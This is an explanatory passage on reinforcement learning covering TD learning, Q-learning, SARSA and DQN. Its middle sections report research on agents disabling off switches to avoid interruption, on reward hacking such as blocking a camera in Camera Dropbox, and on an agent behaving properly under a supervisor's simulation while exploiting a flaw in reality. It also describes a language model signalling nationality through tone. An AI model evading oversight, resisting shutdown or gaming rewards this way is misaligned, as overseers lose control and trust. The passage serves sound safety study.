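| Two steps | 0 | 2.03 | 4.05 | 5.57 | 6.58 | 7.21 |
| Full return | 4.05 | 6.08 | 7.09 | 7.59 | 7.85 | 7.97 |

*Eligibility traces* pass rewards back over many distances at once, without storing the run. Each state has a trace $e(s)$ that jumps when the agent visits the state and then fades. *TD(λ)* applies every TD error to all states in proportion to their traces:

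$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbb{1}[s = s_t], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[s = s_t]$ is 1 for the current state and 0 for all others. The parameter $\lambda$ (lambda), which ranges from 0 to 1, controls how quickly the traces fade. On the first pass through the corridor, the only nonzero TD error is the 10 at C. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, the traces are then 1 for C, 0.72 for B and about 0.52 for A, so their estimates rise to 5, 3.6 and 2.59. With $\lambda$ at 0, only C's estimate changes, as in TD(0). With $\lambda$ at 1, the estimates become 5, 4.5 and 4.05, the same as under Monte Carlo learning.

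That last match holds more generally because the full Monte Carlo error is a sum of TD errors. If the estimates stay fixed during the run,

$$G_t - V(s_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \gamma^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

since each intermediate estimate enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Sutton used the undiscounted form of this identity to prove that TD(1), with updates applied at the end of each sequence, makes the same changes as a standard supervised method that learns from final outcomes. The TD version can do its calculations along the way, so it needs less memory.

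### The trade between bias and variance

The full return works best in the corridor, where nothing is random, but it varies more than the one-step target when rewards are random. Suppose each of the corridor's three steps also changes the reward by +5 or −5 with equal probability. The one-step target at A then includes one of these random amounts and has a standard deviation of 5, while the full return includes all three and has a standard deviation of about 7.9.

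The one-step target has lower variance than the full return, but it is also *biased*, meaning wrong on average, which the full return is not. On the first two passes through the corridor, the target at A was 0 when the true value was 8.1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the bias of TD learning shrinks as the estimates improve, while its targets keep their lower variance.

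*On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) restates an error bound by Kearns and Singh that separates sampling error from the error carried over from earlier estimates. After an update with $n$-step returns, the largest error is at most the sampling error in the observed rewards plus $\gamma^n$ times the previous largest error. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a one-step update can leave 90% of the old error, while a ten-step update leaves at most 35%. However, the ten-step update also includes the noise from ten rewards. If the data were logged under another policy, the extra rewards can introduce additional bias.

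An estimate can be a better target than the actual outcome. Sutton gives an example from a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. One day the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad position, and wins anyway. Learning from the outcome gives the new position credit for a win. TD learning gives it a value close to that of the bad position, which is the better judgement because the win came from later luck. This argument depends on the Markov property. If the bad position always led to a win when the player arrived from the new one, TD learning would get the new position's value wrong, as it does in the corridor with the hidden ticket.

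Monte Carlo learning and TD(0) can give different values from the same records. Suppose C in the corridor now pays 20 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent has records of ten runs. Nine started at C, and five of those paid 20. The tenth started at A, passed through B and C, and paid 0. Since this is the only return from A, Monte Carlo learning estimates the value of going on from A as 0. If the agent instead applies TD(0) to the records repeatedly until the estimates settle, the value at C is 10, the average over all ten visits. The value of going on from A is then $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, which happens to be the true value.

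Sutton proved a general result behind this example: with a suitable representation of the states and a small enough step size, repeatedly applying TD(0) to a finite set of data converges to the values that would be correct if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. The outcome-based method converges to the values that best fit the returns already seen, which is a different goal from predicting new returns.

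### Sutton's random walk

Sutton tested these ideas on a simple problem. A walk starts in the middle of a row of seven positions and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches either end. The task is to estimate the probability that the walk will finish at the right end from each of the five inner positions. The true probabilities, from left to right, are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared seven values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

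In the first experiment, each method went through its training set repeatedly until its estimates stopped changing. The average error was lowest with $\lambda$ at 0 and highest with $\lambda$ at 1, the setting that learns from outcomes alone. The original graph contained a mistake, and the corrected one, published as an *Erratum*, covers errors from about 0.19 to 0.25.

In the second experiment, each method saw its ten walks only once, and Sutton chose the best step size for each $\lambda$. Learning from outcomes alone again did worst, but the best $\lambda$ was now close to 0.3. Sutton attributed this to the delay seen in the corridor. If a walk goes straight from the middle to the right-hand end, TD(0) changes only the estimate for the last position before the end. A single presentation doesn't give that change time to spread to earlier positions, as it does when the data are repeated.

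The experiment is small, and its task suits TD learning because the states are fully visible, the outcomes are noisy, and the walks pass through the same few positions many times. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared the two kinds of target on a harder task, predicting partway through a robot's attempt at a task how likely the attempt is to succeed. On the LIBERO set of robot tasks, bootstrapping again had the advantage, and its predictions tracked the progress of an attempt substantially better than those trained on final outcomes.

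### When Q-learning reaches the right values

Q-learning updates its estimates from other estimates that may be badly wrong, so it isn't obvious that it ever arrives at $Q^*$. Watkins's thesis sketched a proof. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student, pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and together they published a full proof. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, showed that in a finite MDP with gamma below 1, the estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under these conditions:

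- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent stores a separate entry for every state and action. Convergence can fail with other representations, a category that includes neural networks.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \ldots$ used on successive tries satisfy $\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty$ and $\sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty$.

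The first condition ensures that the estimates can move far enough. If the step sizes were 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, about 58% of the weight would always stay on the initial guess. The second condition ensures that the effect of noise on the estimates shrinks to zero. A step size of $1/i$ on the $i$-th try meets both conditions. A constant step size of 0.5 fails the second, which does no harm in the original corridor because there is no noise. But if C gave a reward of 20 or 0 at random, the estimate would keep jumping above and below 10.

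The theorem doesn't require the updates to come from one continuous run, or the agent to choose good actions while learning. It does require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. This is a demanding condition, but Watkins and Dayan note that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition in this setting.

The proof models the agent's experience as a card game. Each card records one step's state, action, reward, next state and step size. The cards are stacked with the newest on top, and a card at the bottom lists the initial estimates. To take an action in some state, a player searches down the stack for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is the step size on the card. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. On heads, the player receives the reward, moves to the next state on the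 card and continues with only the older cards beneath it. A player who reaches the bottom receives the initial estimate.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the Q-learning estimate always equals the best expected return in this game. After three passes through the corridor, a player starting at A can collect the 10 only by getting heads on the A card from the third pass, the B card from the second and the C card from the first. The probability of this is 1/8, so the expected return is $8.1/8 \approx 1.01$, which matches the table. After six passes, the player needs at least three heads in six tosses, which has probability 42/64, so the expected return is 5.32. As the stack grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real MDP, so its best returns approach $Q^*$.

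### What bootstrapping is worth

The 1992 theorem gives no indication of how long convergence takes. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, give a bound for a finite number of samples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples that Q-learning needs to bring its expected largest error down to $\epsilon$ grows no faster than

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^5\,d^3}$$

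where $d$ is the share of samples that goes to the least-visited state and action. Raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this bound by 100,000, and halving $d$ multiplies it by 8. These are worst-case figures from a general method of analysis. Chen and Maguluri state that the bound is looser than the known theoretical limit, so actual learning may be much faster.

Pan and Schölkopf analyze variance to explain one way bootstrapping helps. They study an agent that learns in phases. In each phase, it collects the same number of short runs from every state and then updates all the values together. They prove that, after many phases, the TD estimate has no higher variance than a Monte Carlo estimate from the same number of full runs per state, however many steps each TD update covers. The TD learner has used data from many phases by then, so they also compare methods on equal amounts of data.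 In that comparison, several successive short updates have no more variance than one long update that covers the same total number of steps from the same starting estimates.

The reduction comes from pooling. Suppose going on from A could lead to any of ten rooms, and the agent has an estimate for each room based on ten runs. Ten new steps from A, each into a different room, then draw on about a hundred earlier runs. If all ten steps lead to the same room, they draw on only ten runs, and the advantage disappears. This happens in the original corridor, where going on from A always leads to B. TD learning still did better in the ten-run example, but that was because the agent had visited C ten times and A only once.

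How much bootstrapping an agent should use therefore depends on the environment, and no general theorem settles it. Chen and Maguluri describe upper bounds on the error of $n$-step TD that depend explicitly on $n$, but a method with a worse upper bound may still learn faster in practice. Proving that one value of $n$ is better would also require matching lower bounds, and the efficiency of bootstrapping remains an open problem.

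## Whose future behaviour does a Q-value assume?

In the corridor, the value of 8.1 for going on from A assumes that the agent will also go on at B. Every Q-value assumes something about the agent's later actions, and for a learned Q-value the update rule determines what that assumption is.

*SARSA* uses the action that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\,]$$

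SARSA is named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in its update. Q-learning uses $\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')$ where SARSA uses $Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$, so it updates towards the value of the best-valued next action even when the agent takes a different one. SARSA is *on-policy* because it learns the values of the policy that produces its data, including any exploration and mistakes. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it learns the values of the best policy from data that another policy may have produced.

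### The corridor with an unreliable agent

Suppose the agent already has the correct values at B, 9 for going on and 0 for quitting, and that it quits there with probability $p$ and otherwise goes on. Each time it goes on from A, Q-learning's target is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. SARSA's target is 8.1 if the agent then goes on from B and 0 if it quits. With shrinking step sizes, SARSA's estimate settles at the average of its targets, $8.1(1-p)$.

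| Chance of quitting at B | SARSA's value for going on at A | Q-learning's value | SARSA's greedy choice at A | Q-learning's greedy choice at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | go on | go on |
| 0.2 | 6.48 | 8.1 | go on | go on |
| 0.4 | 4.86 | 8.1 | take | go on |
| 0.6 | 3.24 | 8.1 | take | go on |

SARSA's choice changes when $p$ exceeds $1 - 5/8.1$, or about 0.38. Both columns of values are correct, but for different policies. (Taking a maximum over noisy estimates also tends to make Q-learning's values too high, which is a separate problem.)

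SARSA's value is more useful if the agent quits because of a permanent fault, while Q-learning's 8.1 is more useful if the agent quits only because it is exploring and will stop exploring after training. An epsilon-greedy agent that prefers to go on at B quits there with probability $\varepsilon/2$, so $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed about 0.77 to change SARSA's choice. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action, SARSA's values also converge to $Q^*$.

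In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved a general result that covers both methods. If a rule for choosing the next action in the target settles over time, and some table of values satisfies the matching Bellman equation, then the estimates converge to that table, under the usual conditions on rewards, step sizes and exploration. The designer can therefore choose which future behaviour the values describe by choosing this rule.

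### Walking along a cliff

A standard textbook experiment shows the same difference on a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and both methods explore with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

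The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, for a return of −13. A path along the top row takes 17 moves, for a return of −17. Q-learning learned the path along the edge, while SARSA learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. But SARSA's returns were higher during learning, at roughly −25 per run compared with roughly −50 for Q-learning.

Exploration causes the gap. An agent on the edge moves at random one time in ten, and one random move in four is downwards, so each step has a 2.5% chance of a fall. Over the ten cells beside the cliff, the chance of a fall is about 22% per crossing. When the agent steps off, SARSA uses the very low value of that move to update the value of the move that brought the agent to the edge, so moves to the edge get lower values. Q-learning's target uses the best move from each edge cell, which is never a fall. If $\varepsilon$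 shrinks gradually to zero, both methods learn the shortest path.

### When someone else changes the action

An agent's actions may differ from the best ones because a human operator steps in, as well as because the agent explores. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or earn more by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If the robot's values include these interruptions, going outside gets a lower value, although the operator never meant to discourage it. A robot might even learn to disable its off switch to avoid being interrupted.

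In their solution, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, so the agent's record shows it taking the action that the operator imposed. In the corridor, an operator might sometimes make the agent quit at B. SARSA's value for going on at A then falls to $8.1(1-p)$, while Q-learning's remains 8.1. With enough interruptions, the SARSA agent avoids B altogether.

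They proved that Q-learning is *safely interruptible*, meaning that in the long run the agent's own policy is optimal for a world in which no further interruptions occur. The proof needs the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem, including unlimited exploration despite the interruptions, and three more:

- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent's own policy becomes greedy over time.
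- Interruptions are not certain to take effect. Their probability may approach 1, but slowly enough to leave room for exploration.

The last condition matters because if an operator always stopped the agent at B, the agent would never learn the value of continuing from there. In one schedule that works, exploration decreases in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far, and the probability of interruption approaches 1 at the same rate.

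Orseau and Armstrong also proved that plain SARSA lacks this property. Their counterexample has two states and a gamma of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and get a reward of 0.9, or get a reward of 1 by moving to the second state. There it can get another 1 unless an operator forces an action with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, getting 1 at every step is worth 2, while staying in the first state forever is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so SARSA learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. *Safe SARSA* fixes this with a small change: it draws the next action in the target from the agent's own policy, even when the operator replaces that action.

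### The off switch and the whisky

An agent should not always ignore changes to its actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes two small test environments, one in which the agent should ignore such changes and one in which it should take them into account.

In the first, the direct path to a goal worth 50 passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which leaves it stuck for the rest of the run. A detour lets it press a button that disables the interruption. Each step costs 1, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same test, the direct path takes 8 steps and returns 42 when the agent isn't interrupted, while the detour takes 12 steps and returns 38. An interrupted run returns −100, so the direct path averages −29. An agent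 that includes interrupted runs in its average should therefore press the button, but the designers want it to leave the button alone.

In the second environment, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to gold worth 50. After drinking, it acts at random most of the time and struggles to reach the gold. Here the designers want the agent to take the whisky's effect into account, but Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold.

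Langlois and Everitt trained several methods on both tasks, with a smaller grid for the whisky, and looked at which way the trained agents tended to move at their first decision:

| Method | Next action in the target | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best-valued action | no | yes |
| Virtual SARSA | drawn from the agent's own policy | no | yes |
| Plain SARSA | action actually carried out | yes | no |

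Leike and colleagues had explained such differences by whether a method is on-policy or off-policy. Virtual SARSA, which works like Safe SARSA, doesn't fit that explanation, because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. The differences depend instead on whether the target uses the action the agent's policy would choose or the one that was carried out.

The number of steps in the target also affects whose behaviour a Q-value assumes. A three-step target includes rewards from the agent's actual drunken behaviour, so it is partly on-policy. With three-step targets, Rainbow, a neural-network form of Q-learning, quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so Leike and colleagues used one-step targets instead.

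One method can pass both tests if the designer chooses which action to record. Suppose the agent in the corridor tries to go on at B, but something ends the run with probability $p$. If the designer records the action as "quit", the interruption does not lower Q-learning's value at A. If the designer records it as "go on", the interruption counts as a possible result of going on, and the value at A falls to $8.1(1-p)$. Recording the off switch in the first way and the whisky in the second gives the desired behaviour in both tests.

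In Langlois and Everitt's third experiment, the gap between the Q-values and the rewards the agent receives is larger. The agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, and the reward has a flaw that it can exploit. Exploiting the flaw gives a reward of 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, while doing the task properly gives 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real run and the agent gets −3. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning learned to choose reality and to exploit the flaw in both simulation and reality. Its Q-value for exploiting the flaw in reality is 3, the reward the agent would get if the supervisor allowed that action, but the agent gets −3.

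Plain SARSA chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there for a reward of 1. An evolutionary method, which searches directly for policies with high total reward, found one that gets around the supervisor by behaving properly in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt write that Q-learning's failure is arguably preferable, despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

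These proofs cover only tables of values and long-run behaviour, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for policies can easily be made safely interruptible. Indifferent values alone would also not meet current safety guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, with no way for the agent to tamper with the controls. It recommends building those controls outside the agent's reasoning loop.

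### Removing the future from the update

When gamma is 0, the next action drops out of the target, and only the immediate reward remains. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used this kind of *myopic* training to prevent some forms of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on multi-step hacking, where an early action earns no reward itself but sets up a later one. Ordinary training reinforces the early action by passing the later reward back to it, which myopic training does not do.

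It also has no reason to reinforce useful preparation. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", therefore adds an approval reward $r^A$, an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later:

$$Q_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

If the overseer assigns an approval of 8.1 to the action of going on at A, the agent goes on. The value still includes the overseer's prediction of the future. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the expected later return under an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, assuming perfect optimization.

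One experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The run ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the intended behaviour is to deliver one box. The agent can instead block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The approval came from the calculated values of a policy that behaved as intended.

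Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures for neural-network agents from the original team's released data. After ordinary training, agents hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, they hacked it 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and the training removed the habit, so MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

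MONA earns less measured reward here because an honest run earns at most 1 before step penalties, while a hacked run earns 2. The lost reward came from cheating, but MONA would also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it would rarely, if ever, find a move like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and expert players at first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

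Good approval may also be hard to obtain. Heath replaced the exact approval with estimates learned from data, and the best run had no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour. That run had 1,536 training steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, so the low figure may reflect too little training. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence, since an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to hack.

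The approval must also not depend on observing what happens next. In another experiment, a language model agent summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on the decisions a frozen model made from each summary. The agent learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model used that signal in its decisions. Myopic training had removed the agent's own later behaviour from the training signal, but the approval had added the frozen model's behaviour.

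### Comparing a Q-value with actual returns

A Q-value can be correct for a policy that the agent does not follow, and the TD errors won't show the mismatch. Suppose a Q-learning agent has the correct $Q^*$ for every action in the corridor but quits at B half the time. Its TD error is 0 at every step, including when it quits. But after going on from A, it gets a return of 8.1 in half of the runs and 0 in the rest, an average of 4.05.

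If a Q-value differs from the average of many full returns, either the estimate is wrong or it describes a different policy from the one that produced the returns. The average TD error for each state and action helps to distinguish these cases. In a small problem with a table of values, if the Q-learning errors average zero for every state and action, the values are $Q^*$, so any remaining difference comes from the agent's behaviour.

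A Q-value can also underestimate what the agent will later earn. If a SARSA agent quits at B 20% of the time during training because it is exploring, it learns a value of 6.48 for going on from A. Once it stops exploring, it earns 8.1.

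## How does DQN learn Q-values with a neural network?

The table for the corridor has five entries, one for each action in each state. A video game has far too many states for a table. If the state is a stack of four grey images, each 84 pixels square with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible states has about 68,000 digits. An agent would almost never see the same state twice, and a state that differed by one pixel from one it had already seen would have its own entry, still at its starting value.

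A deep Q-network (*DQN*) replaces the table with a neural network, a chain of calculations whose result depends on a large set of adjustable parameters $\theta$. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind developed it to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented the first version, and *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2015) presented the standard one.

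### What the network adds

The network takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Some earlier designs took both the state and an action as input, so an agent with 18 actions had to run the network 18 times to compare them. DQN needs only one run, or *forward pass*, per decision.

The network also generalises. It has fewer than two million parameters, and every Q-value depends on many of them, so an update in one state changes the values in others. For example, suppose the value of going on in the corridor is a single parameter $w$ times a fixed number for each state (0.81 at A, 0.9 at B and 1 at C). If $w$ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5, the first reward of 10 at C raises $w$ to 5. The estimate at A immediately becomes 4.05, whereas with a table it didn't change until the third pass.

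Generalisation can also make estimates worse. If the estimated value of quitting at B were $0.9w$ too, the same update would raise it to 4.5, although quitting is worth 0. In a real network, the earlier layers compute numbers like the fixed 0.9 from the image, and training adjusts those layers as well.

### Acting without a simulation

DQN is model-free, so a trained agent runs the network on the current images and picks the action with the highest output, without predicting the next screen or searching ahead. Later rewards enter the Q-values only during training.

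Mnih and colleagues' 2015 paper illustrates this with a sequence from the game Pong. At first, the ball is heading towards the agent's side, and the values of all the actions are around 0.7. A little later, the agent has to start moving its paddle up to reach the ball. The value of "up" stays high, but the value of "down" falls to −0.9, because moving down would now lose the ball and a point. The network outputs this low value because similar screens and actions led to lost points during training, not because it computes the ball's path to the edge of the screen.

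### From the screen to the state

A single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so it lacks the Markov property. DQN therefore uses the last four images, converted to grayscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. These show most short-term motion, but they can still miss something that happened earlier in the game.

The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, which lets it play about four times as many games for the same computation. In 2013, this made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible to the agent, so Mnih and colleagues switched to every third frame for that game alone. The 2015 version instead combines each frame with the one before it, keeping the brighter value of each pixel, so that flickering objects stay visible.

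The images pass through three *convolutional* layers, which slide small filters across each image to detect patterns wherever they occur. Two more layers turn the results into 4 to 18 Q-values, depending on the game.

During training, the agent explores with the epsilon-greedy method. The value of $\varepsilon$ starts at 1, so every action is random at first. It falls steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames and stays there.

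### The replay buffer

After each step, the agent stores the state, action, reward and next state in a *replay buffer*, which holds the most recent million steps. Every four steps, it learns from a random sample of 32 stored steps rather than directly from the latest step. It therefore uses each stored step about eight times on average.

Mnih and colleagues give two further reasons for the buffer. First, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a run of updates on them would push the shared parameters repeatedly in the same direction. Second, the agent's behaviour and its training data form a feedback loop. If "left" has the highest value, the agent goes left and mostly collects data from the left side of the screen. When the highest value switches to "right", the data switch too, and the parameters can swing back and forth or grow without limit. Sampling randomly from a million steps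 weakens this loop by mixing data from many earlier policies.

Because of this mixture, DQN has to learn off-policy, so it uses Q-learning's update rather than SARSA's. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that turning off replay made performance much worse.

### The target network and the loss

Unlike in a table, updating the value at B in a network may also change the value at C, which is part of B's target. The 2015 version of DQN therefore keeps a second copy of the network, the *target network*, with parameters $\theta^-$. Training doesn't adjust this copy, but the agent overwrites it with the current parameters at regular intervals, thousands of steps apart.

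Training then reduces the *loss*, the average squared gap between targets and estimates:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

The average is over steps drawn at random from the buffer. The expression in round brackets is the Q-learning TD error, which uses the frozen parameters for the target and the current ones for the estimate. Suppose one stored step is going on from B to C, the target network gives 8 for going on at C, and the current network gives 6 for going on at B. The target is $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$ and the error is 1.2, so this step contributes a squared error of 1.44 to the loss. Even if the current network's value for going on at C rises to 9, the target stays at 7.2 until the current parameters are next copied into the target network.

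In its simplest form, the resulting update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

where the *gradient* $\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$ lists how strongly each parameter affects this Q-value. Parameters with a larger effect change more. If every state and action had its own parameter, the gradient would be 1 for that parameter and 0 for all others. With the target parameters refreshed at every step, the rule would then be ordinary Q-learning with a table.

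*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) gives the loss with $\theta$ and $\theta^-$ swapped. Taken literally, that version would adjust the value at C to fit an old estimate at B, so information about rewards would no longer travel back towards earlier decisions.

During training, DQN also counts every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1, because scores in some games rise by single points and in others by hundreds. This lets DQN use the same settings for every game, but the Q-values predict a discounted count of positive rewards minus negative ones, not the score. In the corridor, the rewards of 5 and 10 would both become 1. Taking the 5 would be worth 1 and going on to the 10 would be worth 0.81, so even a perfectly trained agent would take the smaller reward. With DQN's own gamma of 0.99, going on would still be worth only 0.98.

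### What DQN achieved on Atari games

The 2013 version learned seven games. It scored higher than earlier learning methods on six of them and beat an expert human player on three: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It averaged 168 in Breakout, compared with the human's 31, but only 1,705 in Seaquest, where the human scored 28,010.

For the 2015 paper, Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 49 games, using the same design and settings. Each network trained on about 38 days' worth of play. They compared DQN with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%, DQN scored above 75% on 29 games. It also beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 games.

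Some of the learned behaviour depended on rewards well in the future. In Breakout, the agent learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the brick wall so that the ball would bounce behind it and destroy many bricks. The highest Q-value rose from about 17 to about 21 just before the ball broke through and the extra rewards began. But in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of moves before scoring, DQN scored zero.

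Later systems have surpassed these results. *Rainbow*, published in 2018, combined several improvements to DQN. In 2020, Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 games in an extended set. According to the reinforcement learning textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Agent57 used a meta-controller, which adjusts how the agent learns in each game.

### How learning can become unstable

The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes a table. Without one, updates can drive the estimates away from the true values, and two states are enough to show how. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which one parameter $w$ determines both values:

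$$V(s_1) = w, \qquad V(s_2) = 2w$$

The first state leads to the second, and every reward is 0. Both true values are therefore 0, and the correct parameter is $w = 0$. Now suppose the agent updates only the first state. Its target is $\gamma \times 2w$ and its estimate is $w$, so

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = \big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w$$

If gamma is above 0.5, the factor in square brackets is greater than 1, and $w$ moves further from 0 with every update. With gamma at 0.9, a step size of 0.1 and $w$ starting at 1, the first target is 1.8. The update raises $w$ to 1.08, but this also raises the target to 1.944, so the gap between them grows from 0.8 to 0.864. After 100 updates $w$ is about 2,200, although the agent has never received a reward.

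This failure needs three ingredients, a combination that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook calls the *deadly triad*:

- *Function approximation*, meaning that the values share parameters. With a table, an update to the first state would leave the second alone.
- *Bootstrapping*. If the agent learned from full returns, every target would be 0 and $w$ would shrink towards 0.
- *Off-policy data*. In the original example, an agent that reaches the second state usually stays there for many steps. An on-policy learner would update that state each time, and those updates reduce $w$. If the state always led back to itself and gamma were 0.9, more than two such updates for each update of the first state would be enough to bring $w$ back to 0.

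DQN has all three. A target network alone doesn't remove the problem, even in this small example. While the target parameter is frozen at $w^-$, the current parameter moves towards $1.8w^-$. Each copy then sets the target to the current parameter, so $w$ can still grow by up to 80% per copy. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves convergence for several methods with target networks, but the proofs cover linear functions, and the methods add a penalty on large parameters and a modified rule for updating the target network.

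### How often DQN diverges in practice

To find out how often this happens with real networks, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. With rewards between −1 and 1 and gamma at 0.99, no true Q-value can exceed 100 in size. They counted a run as *soft divergence* if any estimate exceeded that limit.

In more than 57,000 runs, the estimates never grew without bound. Many passed a million but typically fell back below 100. Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which used the same network for estimates and targets. It occurred in around 10% of runs with double Q-learning, a variant that uses a target network and corrects for overestimation.

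For plain Q-learning, the rate also depended on each ingredient of the triad:

| What changed | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|
| From one-step to ten-step targets (less bootstrapping) | 94% | 21% |
| From the smallest to larger networks | 53% | 67% |
| From uniform to heavily prioritised replay (more off-policy) | 52% | 77% |

*Prioritised replay* samples steps with large TD errors more often. The researchers expected a larger network to behave more like a table, but the result for network size contradicted this. Larger networks still tended to play better.

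Agents with unrealistic values usually played badly, but some with estimates around 1,000, at least ten times the possible maximum, still played reasonably well. Their estimates put the actions in roughly the right order, and greedy choice depends only on that order. Each run lasted only about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual training time, so the experiment shows more about early learning than about fully trained agents.

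### Why the maximum overestimates

Q-learning also has a bias that doesn't depend on divergence. Suppose two actions in a state are both worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average. But the larger of the two is 1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 only when both errors are negative, so its average is

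$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-1) = 0.5$$

Q-learning uses this maximum in its target. With gamma at 0.9, the target for an action that leads to this state is 0.45 too high on average. This error adds 0.405 to the target for an action one step earlier, on top of any new bias from the maximum at that action's next state.

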